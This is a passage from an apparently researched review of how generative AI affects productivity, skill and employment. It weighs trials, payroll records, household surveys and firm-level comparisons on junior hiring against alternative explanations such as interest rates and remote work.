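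A person therefore improves the result when they have information the model lacks and can recognise its mistakes, and worsens it when they overrule a better model or defer to it on a case it gets wrong. If the pattern in the meta-analysis holds, people will improve the answer on fewer tasks as AI improves. There may already be few such tasks among self-contained documents like those in GDPval, though more remain in work such as finding out what the client wants.

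Dividing the cases between people and AI can work much better than having both judge every case. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray that screens for breast cancer. The MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in 2026, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one in which AI first rated the risk of each scan. Low-risk scans then went to one radiologist, and high-risk scans went to two, with suspicious areas marked. According to Imas, radiologists did 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without it, or about 1.2 per woman instead of two. They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups. Between screenings, 82 cancers appeared in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

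MASAI is the strongest evidence that AI can take over a large share of an expert task without harming patients, since screening with AI required 44 percent fewer readings and found more disease. The trial took place in one country with experienced radiologists, and a radiologist still looked at every scan. Reading mammograms is also only part of a radiologist's job.

Evidence about lawyers is thinner. In a 2023 experiment, AI helped law students on an exam, mostly the weaker ones. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a later trial of o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources first. Both improved the quality of the work on most tasks and saved a lot of time. The trial compared people with and without AI, so it does not show whether a lawyer improves on what the tool would have produced alone.

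### Whether people lose skill by relying on AI

If doctors get worse at working without AI, a hospital has less reason to treat them as an independent check on it. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported such a decline among doctors who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI that points out suspicious growths during a colonoscopy, then did some colonoscopies with it and some without, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared only the colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before the change and 648 in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced.

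The share of unaided colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients after the change. Autor notes that 11 of the 15 doctors found adenomas less often than before and four found them more often, so the drop was not due to a few careless doctors.

The study has serious weaknesses. It had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed in those months, such as staffing or the patients themselves, could have caused the fall. Nobody knows how many patients really had adenomas, and their similar age and sex before and after is only weak evidence that the two groups were alike. The fall was also larger at centres that had started with higher rates, which might be a return to normal after an unusually good period. In randomised trials, the same kind of AI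 raises detection by 5 to 20 percentage points, so a centre where the tool is always running may still find more adenomas than it did before AI. The harm would fall on patients whose doctor has to work without the tool.

People who are still learning may lose more from using AI. In a randomised experiment that Imas summarises, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI help. The engineers who used AI scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, and the others scored 67 percent. The gap was largest on finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Engineers who handed the whole task to AI scored lowest, while those who asked it to explain the code or the concepts scored 65 percent or more.

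Other trials found that people kept some of what they gained. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that when the support assistant was down, agents still did better than before they had it, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. In the Argentine experiment, everyone answered follow-up questions without AI straight after the task. Less-educated people who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, but still 0.2 lower than the more educated. Only people who had used AI heavily and put sustained effort into the task did much better on these questions. In a randomised experiment, Reyes, an economist at Middlebury College, found that students learned more with AI, partly because they spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information.

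These results fit together if AI teaches people who keep thinking about the problem and deskills those who stop. The support agents had to read each suggestion and decide whether to send it, whereas an engineer can accept working code without understanding it. Employers who reward speed will tend to encourage people to accept AI output without thinking it through, which could cause the shortage of experienced evaluators in Li Gan's model. No trial has followed professionals for the years this shortage would take to develop.

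### Why these trials cannot show displacement

In these trials, some workers get AI and others don't, but the employer keeps both groups in their jobs, so the trials can't show whether higher productivity would lead to layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that fewer agents quit after getting the AI assistant, mainly among newer agents. This finding covers resignations, not layoffs, and the study did not observe hiring or wages.

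Trials measure productivity but not the elasticity of demand, which determines whether higher productivity adds or removes jobs. If a company passed on the support agents' 15 percent gain in full as lower prices, employment would fall by about 7 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and rise by about 7 percent at 1.5.

A gain for one worker may also disappear once every worker has the tool. A copywriter who is the only one with ChatGPT can take on more clients at the old rate, but when all copywriters have it, they compete for the same clients and the rate falls. In a trial, only some people have the tool and prices do not change, so participants' gains are weak evidence of what a whole profession would earn.

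Trials are also short compared with the time firms take to reorganise work. SIEPR cautions that the published estimates cover single tasks over short periods. The Argentine experiment lasted about 20 minutes and the Alibaba trial four weeks. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the trial ended, which left no comparison group. Keeping the comparison group from using AI is hard in longer trials. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a six-month experiment with more than 7,000 office workers at several firms, in which a random group received Microsoft's Copilot. The others could still use ChatGPT, which would make Copilot's effect look smaller than the effect of AI as a whole.

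Harang Ju and Sinan Aral came closer to testing replacement in 2025, when they had 2,310 people make advertisements with either another person or an AI partner. According to Imas, pairs that included AI produced about 73 percent more advertising text per worker, while pairs of people made better images. The AI took the place of a human colleague, but participants had been recruited for the experiment, so no one lost a job.

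Even when AI narrows the gap between novices and experienced workers, it is unclear whom employers will want. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that a firm whose novices become 30 percent more productive might hire more of them, or might develop the AI further until it needs none. Experienced agents could be in less demand in either case, because their advantage over novices has shrunk. Which option firms choose will be visible only in payroll records from after the trial.

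## Employment data by occupation and age

The clearest change in employment records since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 is that US employers have hired fewer people aged 22 to 25 into the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of the change AI caused.

### Comparing occupations by exposure

In most of these studies, researchers rank occupations by an AI exposure score, split them into five groups, and compare how employment in each group changed after ChatGPT's release. They use the least exposed group as the baseline, which assumes that employment in every group would have grown at the same rate without AI.

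Differences in employment between occupations more and less exposed to AI can easily have other causes. Brookings points out that exposed occupations may also differ from others in how much employers over-hired during the pandemic, how easily the work can be done remotely, and how much they depend on immigrant workers or suffer from tariffs. The result can also depend on how exposure is measured, since several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on actual use of AI.

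The employment gap between exposed and unexposed occupations can overstate the jobs lost to AI when people move from one group to the other. Suppose each group employs 100 young people, and ten who would have become analysts become electricians instead. The exposed group shrinks by 10 percent and the other grows by 10 percent, a gap of 20 percentage points, though nobody is out of work. The comparison can also understate the effect of AI, because it misses job losses that affect all the groups equally.

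### The payroll study

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025; revised August 2026). It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The sample follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It is limited to a fixed set of firms so that new ADP customers don't show up as job growth. The paper ranks occupations by GPT-4's version of the half-weight scores from Eloundou and colleagues.

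Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had also grown by 10 percent. The same shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

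A separate estimate compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, at firms that had been in the records since January 2018.

| Age | Employment growth in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 points |
| 26–30 | −4.8 points |
| 31–34 | −1.4 points |
| 35–40 | +0.1 points |
| 41–49 | +3.1 points |
| 50 and over | −0.9 points |

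Only the figure for the youngest group is too large to be due to chance. A general slump in, say, finance should have hurt a 45-year-old analyst too, but experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

The shortfall comes mainly from employers leaving junior posts unfilled, rather than dismissing young analysts and programmers in unusual numbers. Since 2022, workers of all ages have left their jobs less often. Among young workers, the drop in exits was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. Hiring rates, by contrast, diverged between the two groups. However, a study of unemployment claims in California, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found signs of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

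Pay has hardly changed, and trends in base salaries differ little by age or exposure to AI. Starting pay for young new hires shows no clear relationship with exposure. Base salaries may not show an effect because they exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in the highly paid exposed occupations, and because firms are often slow to change salaries. In Autor and Thompson's model, the effects on pay of losing expert tasks and of losing simple ones could also cancel out.

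The kind of AI use seems to matter more than the amount. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to measure how much people use Claude for automating and for complementary work in each occupation, and analysed both measures together with total use. For workers aged 22 to 25, one standard deviation more automating use was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. For those aged 26 to 30, growth was 4 points lower, and the difference kept shrinking with age. Complementary use showed no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but one standard deviation more of it was associated with 2.4 points of extra growth for workers aged 41 to 49.

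This is the study's most specific link between the shortfall and AI, because there is no obvious reason for the effects of rising interest rates or excess pandemic hiring to vary with how people use a chatbot. However, it relies on data from one company's customers and on a narrow distinction between delegating a task to AI and working on it with AI. The fall was also steepest in the states that use Claude most, at about 19 percent for young workers in the most exposed occupations. That is weaker evidence, because a state may use a lot of AI if it has many technology firms, and those firms had other reasons to cut hiring.

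### Education, earlier trends and the sample

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as facts about the labour market, not as estimates of AI's effect. To test other explanations, they recalculated the gap for the youngest workers while holding other features of the occupations constant.

| Feature held constant | Gap between most and least exposed fifths, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
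| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Holding education constant halves the gap, and what remains after holding all three features constant could be due to chance. Graduates' jobs may have suffered for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case AI did not cause about half the gap. Or AI may replace exactly the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so that holding education constant removes part of AI's own effect. The data cannot easily separate these explanations, because in every occupation in the least exposed fifth, at most 35 percent of workers hold degrees. But education is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since exposed occupations in which few workers have degrees also lost young workers.

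Trends before ChatGPT raise a similar doubt. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. Among young workers, employment in exposed occupations relative to unexposed ones rose by about 13 percentage points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. It was back to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and then fell about 17 points below it, which a return to normal would not explain.

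AI's effect may also have started later than the charts suggest. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, a February 2026 note, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compared exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm in the same month, so that a company-wide hiring freeze would not count as an effect of AI. In this comparison, the decline became notable only in 2024, and they accept that other factors caused at least part of the earlier fall. The within-firm estimates also proved sensitive to changes in how they processed the data for the August revision, so they now put more weight on the simple comparison.

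The ADP sample over-represents large firms and exposed occupations, which is another reason for doubt. The American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, shows a gap of only 2.2 points between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024, which could be chance, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP records. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. The sources differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing much better than unexposed ones. Part of that difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights respondents. The 19 percent figure is therefore reasonably good evidence about office industries, where most of the analytical jobs are, but poor evidence about the whole economy.

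Using government employment records, Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found that hiring of young people fell in exposed industries right after ChatGPT's release. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) notes that, after adjustment, some of these trends may have started earlier. Another study it summarises found that employment grew in the more exposed sectors through 2024.

### What surveys of households show

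National surveys have shown no sign of displacement. The main one is the Current Population Survey, the monthly interviews used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. On 14 October 2026 the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival either. The lab had earlier allowed for other differences between occupations exposed and unexposed to AI, and still found no sign of displacement.

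SIEPR calculates that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. If AI were putting large numbers of professionals out of work, the rise should be clearly larger in the most exposed occupations.

The surveys and the payroll records can both be accurate. In the ADP sample, workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in November 2022, and 57 percent of them were in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, so exposed young workers held about 4 percent of all jobs. A shortfall of 21 jobs for every 100 of these workers is less than 1 percent of total employment. The Current Population Survey's sample is too small to detect a change of that size in a narrow age group.

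Unemployment rates by occupation also miss many graduates who have not found professional work. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job is not counted under any occupation, and one who takes a restaurant job counts as employed. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, about twice the rise in either group of occupations. These surveys are strong evidence against large-scale displacement of people who already have professional jobs, but they provide little evidence about people who never got one.

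### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies job-market data, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than past growth would predict. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place."

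The estimate of about 1.5 million missing jobs is the difference between actual employment of about 31.9 million and the roughly 33.4 million projected by extending the 2005 to 2019 growth trend. Only 700,000 of the missing jobs existed in April 2023. The other 800,000 are growth projected by the trend, so the estimate depends heavily on the trend's slope. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, the projection would be about 1.1 million lower and the gap would shrink to about 400,000. The trend may also overstate normal growth because the 2005 to 2019 period ended with a decade of uninterrupted economic expansion.

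The fall of 700,000 does not depend on a trend line, and it is harder to reconcile with the ADP records, in which exposed occupations grew. The two differ partly because the ADP records follow a fixed set of firms, which includes only firms that survived and so tends to grow faster than the economy, and partly because white-collar jobs and exposed jobs do not fully overlap.

The researchers also found that entry-level roles now make up a smaller share of job adverts in industries that use AI widely. In the year to June 2026, that share was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while in the broader economy it barely changed. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the missing jobs.

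### Interest rates

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) attribute most of the change in young workers' employment to the rate rises. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and so has an interest in the answer. They analysed 238 million US job adverts and found that adverts for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year.

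Firms also had few AI tools to automate with at first. Nearly half the fall in employment that the original payroll study found among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not release its version of ChatGPT for companies until that August, and late that year fewer than 10 percent of large firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months.

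Iscenko and Curto Millet also think the age bands create part of the pattern. If a profession had equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody was hired or left for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 would shrink by a quarter, because its oldest members would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would join. Every older band would stay the same size, because it would gain as many people from below as it lost from above. A freeze that treats all ages alike can therefore look like a loss of jobs only among the young.

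Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the rates at which workers aged out of the band did not change much over their period, and that they found the same divergence in jobs that need no degree, where people start younger. They also found that occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. When they controlled for this sensitivity, the gap was 17.8 points. This test is limited because the sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected consulting or software firms.

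Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, reached a different result using monthly unemployment insurance records. They estimated the risk that workers in each of 22 broad occupational groups would be claiming benefits. This risk is usually 20 to 80 percent lower in occupations exposed to AI. The gap began to shrink early in 2022, and the risk in exposed occupations levelled off soon after ChatGPT appeared. Exposure seemed to have a large effect after November 2022 when they left interest rates out of the calculation, but almost none of it could be attributed to ChatGPT once they let the effect of exposure vary with interest rates.

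However, benefit claims measure job losses, while the shortfall in the payroll records comes from reduced hiring, so the two findings are compatible. Frank and colleagues' study of 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles is stronger evidence against the AI explanation. It found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed occupations at lower rates than earlier classes, and that the gap opened before ChatGPT. It also found that graduates whose courses covered more of what language models can do had shorter job searches after ChatGPT, and higher starting pay if they entered highly exposed occupations. If AI had made those skills worthless to employers, the opposite should have happened.

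A study of job adverts on Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found little indication of a distinct fall in demand due to AI. An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, used the seven-month gap between the Swedish central bank's rate rise in April 2022 and the release of ChatGPT to separate their effects, and found little evidence that ChatGPT affected adverts in Sweden. Adverts are an imperfect guide to who gets hired, because AI makes them easy to write and an employer may fill a junior post with someone experienced. This may be why Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior adverts fell in parallel.

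Interest rates explain the start of the decline better than AI does, but they don't easily explain why the payroll gap has kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates peaked. SIEPR seems right that factors other than AI probably caused the drop around 2022, and that AI becomes a more plausible cause from 2024, when firms had better models and used them more.

### Remote work and pandemic hiring

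The office jobs most exposed to AI are also the ones people can most easily do from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. According to Fortune (2026), the share of new hires going to early-career workers has fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries, and the number of entry-level hires is down 14 to 29 percent.

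When Lambert and Schindler estimated the effects of AI exposure and remote work together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often too small to distinguish from zero. Remote work probably matters because juniors learn by sitting near experienced colleagues. If everyone works from home, new graduates learn more slowly and employers gain less from hiring them.

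Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the calculation as closely as they could with ADP records, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The results might differ because they defined juniors by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler used seniority estimated from online profiles. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found the same pattern in occupations that people cannot do from home, such as bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks, and remote work does not easily explain this.

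Remote work and AI may have acted together. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic separated routine junior tasks from the rest of office jobs and made them machine-readable. A manager used to sending a remote junior written briefs could later send the same kind of brief to an AI system. In Garicano, Li and Wu's terms, remote work weakened the bundle of tasks in office jobs. If the two causes did act together, a statistical method that credits only one of them would be misleading, because neither would have had its full effect alone.

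Pandemic hiring is a weaker explanation on its own. If it were the main cause, employment should have fallen most in technology companies, which expanded most. But the gap for young workers stays about the same when computer occupations are excluded, and is only slightly smaller when technology firms are excluded. Pandemic hiring may still matter indirectly. Few workers now leave their jobs, so firms that hired too many people in 2021 have had few vacancies to fill, which most hurts people who do not yet have a job.

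Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that a Danish study found the same age pattern as in the United States, but the pattern was no stronger at employers that encouraged the use of AI.

### Why the youngest workers might lose first

If AI is part of the cause, the pattern needs an explanation, because novices gained more from AI than experts did in most experiments. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the explanation is the kind of knowledge workers have. Graduates arrive with codified knowledge, the kind written down and taught from textbooks, and language models learned from the same texts. Experienced staff also have tacit knowledge from years of practice.

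To test this, they scored occupations on how much formal education they require (codified knowledge) and how much they rely on experience and training at work (tacit knowledge). Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations where codified knowledge matters more, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those where tacit knowledge matters more. Only the second result remained when they held education constant. The test therefore gives stronger support to the idea that tacit knowledge protects experienced staff than to the idea that AI replaces what graduates know.

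Another explanation is that AI makes it less profitable for firms to train juniors. In *Training in the Age of AI* (2025), Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo analyse apprenticeships, in which juniors learn from experts and do routine work in return. Suppose a law firm pays a trainee $60,000 a year, spends $20,000 of a partner's time on teaching, and gets document review worth $85,000. The firm gains $5,000 a year, even if the trainee leaves as soon as the training ends. If AI can review the same documents for $10,000, the trainee's review is worth no more than that, and the firm loses $70,000 a year.

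The firm could recover the money later by paying the trained lawyer less than the lawyer is worth, but a competitor that trained nobody could then offer more. The trainee could accept a much lower salary, but few graduates can live on $10,000 a year minus the cost of teaching. Each firm would rather hire lawyers whom others have trained, and if all firms do this, no firm trains anyone. Decades ago, the economist Gary Becker analysed who pays for portable skills, and Garicano calls the new version "the AI Becker problem".

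The payroll records fit this account fairly well, since hiring has fallen while starting pay has not. They also fit an ordinary slump in which firms are slow to cut salaries. The argument assumes that juniors have nothing else valuable to do, but a trainee who checks AI's reviews or handles clients might be worth more than one who used to read documents. AI may also shorten the training, as it seems to have done for customer support agents.

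### Where future experts would come from

In Li Gan's model, not training juniors eventually leads to a shortage of experienced staff. Enrique Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) is about this problem.

Suppose careers in a profession last 40 years and equal numbers join each year. If recruitment falls by a fifth for ten years and then recovers, the profession shrinks by at most 5 percent, which few people would notice. But 20 years after the cut began, it has a fifth fewer people with 10 to 20 years' experience, the group from which firms choose their partners and hospitals their consultants. Training more people at that point would not quickly replace them.

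Whether a drop in junior hiring becomes a problem depends on how far AI advances before those recruits would have become experts. If AI learns to do senior work too, the profession will need fewer experts and the drop will matter less, though it will still hurt the people who were not hired. If AI can still do only junior work, experts will become scarce and expensive. A single firm cannot protect itself from this by training more people, because they may leave.

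Economists have begun to ask whether AI can displace jobs in their own profession. EconoTimes reports that Claudia Sahm, formerly of the Federal Reserve, has asked where senior leaders would come from if junior roles disappeared. Casey Mulligan, who worked at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, says AI tools he built in two federal offices helped raise demand for economists.

The people who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT appeared are now mostly 26 to 29. If employers only delayed hiring them, the small employment gap among workers aged 26 to 30 should stay small as younger cohorts reach that age. If it grows towards the size of the gap among the youngest workers, those who missed a first job will have lost the experience they needed to get the next one.

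## Comparisons of firms that adopt AI with firms that do not

The relative employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations has fallen since 2022, by 19 percent in the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed. But exposure scores are assigned to occupations and don't measure whether a worker's employer uses AI. If AI caused the decline, it should be larger at companies that use AI. Economists have begun to test this, with conflicting results. In one US study, adopters employ fewer junior staff than other firms; in another, the heaviest adopters employ more; and in Denmark there is no difference.

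### Adopters were different beforehand

Like the comparisons of occupations, these studies mostly compare changes over time. This removes the effect of permanent differences between the groups, such as size, but the estimates are valid only if adopters would have grown at the same rate as other firms if they had not adopted AI.

Comparing adopters with other firms can misstate AI's effect if adopters were already on a different path or if some other event hit them harder. Adopters also differ from other firms in size and industry. Among the 281,111 US firms followed in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025), adopters averaged 546 employees and the others 108. About half the adopters were in information or professional services, compared with about a fifth of the others. In Denmark, larger firms and those with better digital infrastructure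 are more likely to adopt AI (*Who Adopts AI?*, 2026).

A simple comparison of chatbot users with non-users can be misleading. Using Danish pay records, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that people who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than similar people who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but the whole gap existed before ChatGPT.

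Even if the two groups are perfectly matched, the comparison misses AI's effects on firms that do not adopt it. Suppose two agencies employ 100 people each. One adopts AI, wins clients from the other and grows to 110, while its rival shrinks to 85. The comparison suggests that AI added 25 jobs, but the two agencies together have lost five. As with comparisons of occupations, the comparison also misses losses common to both groups, such as when every firm stops hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon.

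### Fewer juniors at US adopters

Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for firms that were hiring people to build generative AI into the firms' own work. They searched 198.8 million job adverts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to pick out the genuine cases from the 603,152 matches. They counted a firm as an adopter if it posted at least one such advert by March 2025. The 10,433 adopters were under 4 percent of the firms but had about 16 percent of the jobs. Staff numbers came from LinkedIn profiles, which the data company Revelio Labs sorts by seniority using job titles, career history and age.

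Junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this pattern seniority-biased technological change, in which technology shifts demand from junior to senior staff.

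The 9 percent fall in junior employment at adopters came mainly from slower hiring and was concentrated in occupations highly exposed to AI. It was largest among juniors from mid-ranked universities. Juniors at adopters hold roughly 7 percent of the jobs in the data, so the fall equals about 0.6 percent of the total.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also studied the content of junior jobs by matching the text of 355,013 job adverts from 1,000 firms to standard lists of tasks. After ChatGPT's release, adopters dropped tasks exposed to AI from junior adverts more than other firms did. The difference between the most and least exposed tasks was about 15 to 17 percentage points, though the estimate is only marginally significant. Senior adverts showed no such change.

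A simple model shows how juniors can gain most from AI in experiments and still lose jobs. Suppose 100 juniors divide their time equally among ten tasks. AI takes over one task, which leaves work for 90, and makes juniors 10 percent more productive at the other nine. If the firm's output stays the same, it then needs only 82 juniors, and they can regain the lost jobs only by taking over tasks from seniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign of such a shift in job adverts. In an experiment nobody loses a task, so only the productivity gain is measured. The model leaves out any jobs created by growth in the firm's output.

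*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence from US job adverts, though it does not separate adopters from other firms. The exposure of advertised work to AI fell from the third quarter of 2023. Firms advertising fewer exposed jobs accounted for 52 percent of the decline, and firms rewriting the tasks within similar jobs accounted for 39 percent. Both changes occurred among junior jobs, while among senior jobs firms mainly advertised fewer exposed ones. But senior adverts are more exposed than junior ones on average, which fits poorly with a model in which AI takes only junior tasks.

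The timing raises a larger doubt, because most of the "adopters" had not yet adopted AI when their junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023. Only about 30 firms a month had posted a first AI advert before then, or roughly 500 of the 10,433 adopters. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected automation, but say their data cannot test this.

Lining firms up instead by the date of their first AI advert shows that junior employment was flat for two years before the advert, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8 percent lower after eight quarters. This is better evidence that adoption itself matters, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms made cuts early, since those cuts should have appeared before the advert.

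A general slowdown in hiring is another possible cause. Juniors change jobs more often than seniors, so a freeze on all hiring shrinks their numbers faster. At adopters' average departure rates, a complete freeze would cut junior staff by roughly 5 or 6 percent a quarter and senior staff by 3 or 4 percent. But a general slowdown would also have slowed the growth of senior staff, which did not happen. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no evidence that junior employment at adopters was more sensitive to interest rates.

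### Denmark: new tasks, unchanged pay

Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Denmark's statistics office, which can send a survey to any resident's digital mailbox and link the answers to official records. In late 2024, about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered questions about their use of chatbots and their employers' policies. They worked in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accounting, law, financial advice and software development. The records gave their monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024.

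Chatbots created new tasks for about 17 percent of users whose employers had taken some initiative on AI, and for about 8 percent of users whose employers had not. About 35 percent of the new AI-related work was checking AI's output or its compliance with rules, and 26 percent was fitting AI into the workplace. Some people who did not use AI also had more to do. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work, mostly from dealing with pupils who had. New tasks of this kind can keep people employed, but detecting AI-written homework deals with a problem that AI created and doesn't make anyone more productive.

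Humlum and Vestergaard compared users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release and found no effect on earnings or hours. Their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent in either direction. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for those who reported saving more than an hour a day. Almost 98 percent of users said that AI had not affected their earnings.

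Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users. Users who switched had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed Danes, but there were too few of them to raise the average. AI may have helped them qualify for better jobs, or people starting a new job may find a chatbot more useful.

Early-career employment fell in several exposed Danish occupations, including software development and legal work, but no more steeply at workplaces that encouraged AI. Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates rule out an additional fall of more than 0.33 percentage points in the early-career share of jobs at those workplaces. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged AI, so its use there could account for at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of the overall fall of about 0.6 points, or less than a quarter.

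This is the strongest evidence against the view that AI adoption caused the loss of junior jobs, but the comparison is imperfect because 41 percent of workers had used a chatbot at work even where employers did nothing to promote AI. Humlum and Vestergaard also acknowledge that firms may have frozen hiring in anticipation of AI whether or not they had adopted it.

### Firms that pay for AI

Payment records show when a firm starts buying AI and how much it spends. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) links the spending of 21,559 US customers of Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, to Revelio's staffing data. A firm counts as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 on AI. The paper compares adopters with firms that adopted later, because firms that never adopted had been growing more slowly for years.

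The third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee increased their staff by about 10 percent, on average, over the following two years. Staff numbers at the other adopters showed no change. Entry-level employment also rose at the heavy spenders, by 12 percent. The 10 percent figure is sometimes reported as the result for all adopters, including in one passage of SIEPR's brief. When Kharazian and colleagues analysed each sector separately, only the information sector, which includes software firms, showed a statistically significant gain.

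The heavy spenders were small and already expanding. They averaged 27 employees, so 10 percent of their staff is fewer than three people. Their median growth in the year before adoption was 8.9 percent, against 1.6 percent at firms that never adopted. They initially spent an average of about $34 per employee a month on AI, or roughly $900 for a firm of average size. By month 18 the estimated gain in staff had reached 32 percent, which is a large effect to attribute to so little spending.

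A start-up that has just raised money tends to hire people and buy software at the same time. Comparing it with start-ups that adopt AI later does not fully separate the effect of AI from the effect of the funding. In 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, the two groups' staff numbers already differed by more than chance would explain. The study is good evidence that heavy AI spending and hiring go together at small technology firms, but weak evidence that the spending causes the hiring.

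Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used the same company's records to study freelancers. He followed firms that had paid for work through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT. More than half of the firms buying freelance work in the second quarter of 2022 bought none three years later. Compared with the firms that had relied least on marketplaces, those that had relied most cut the marketplace share of their spending by 15 percentage points more and raised the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic by 0.8 points more.

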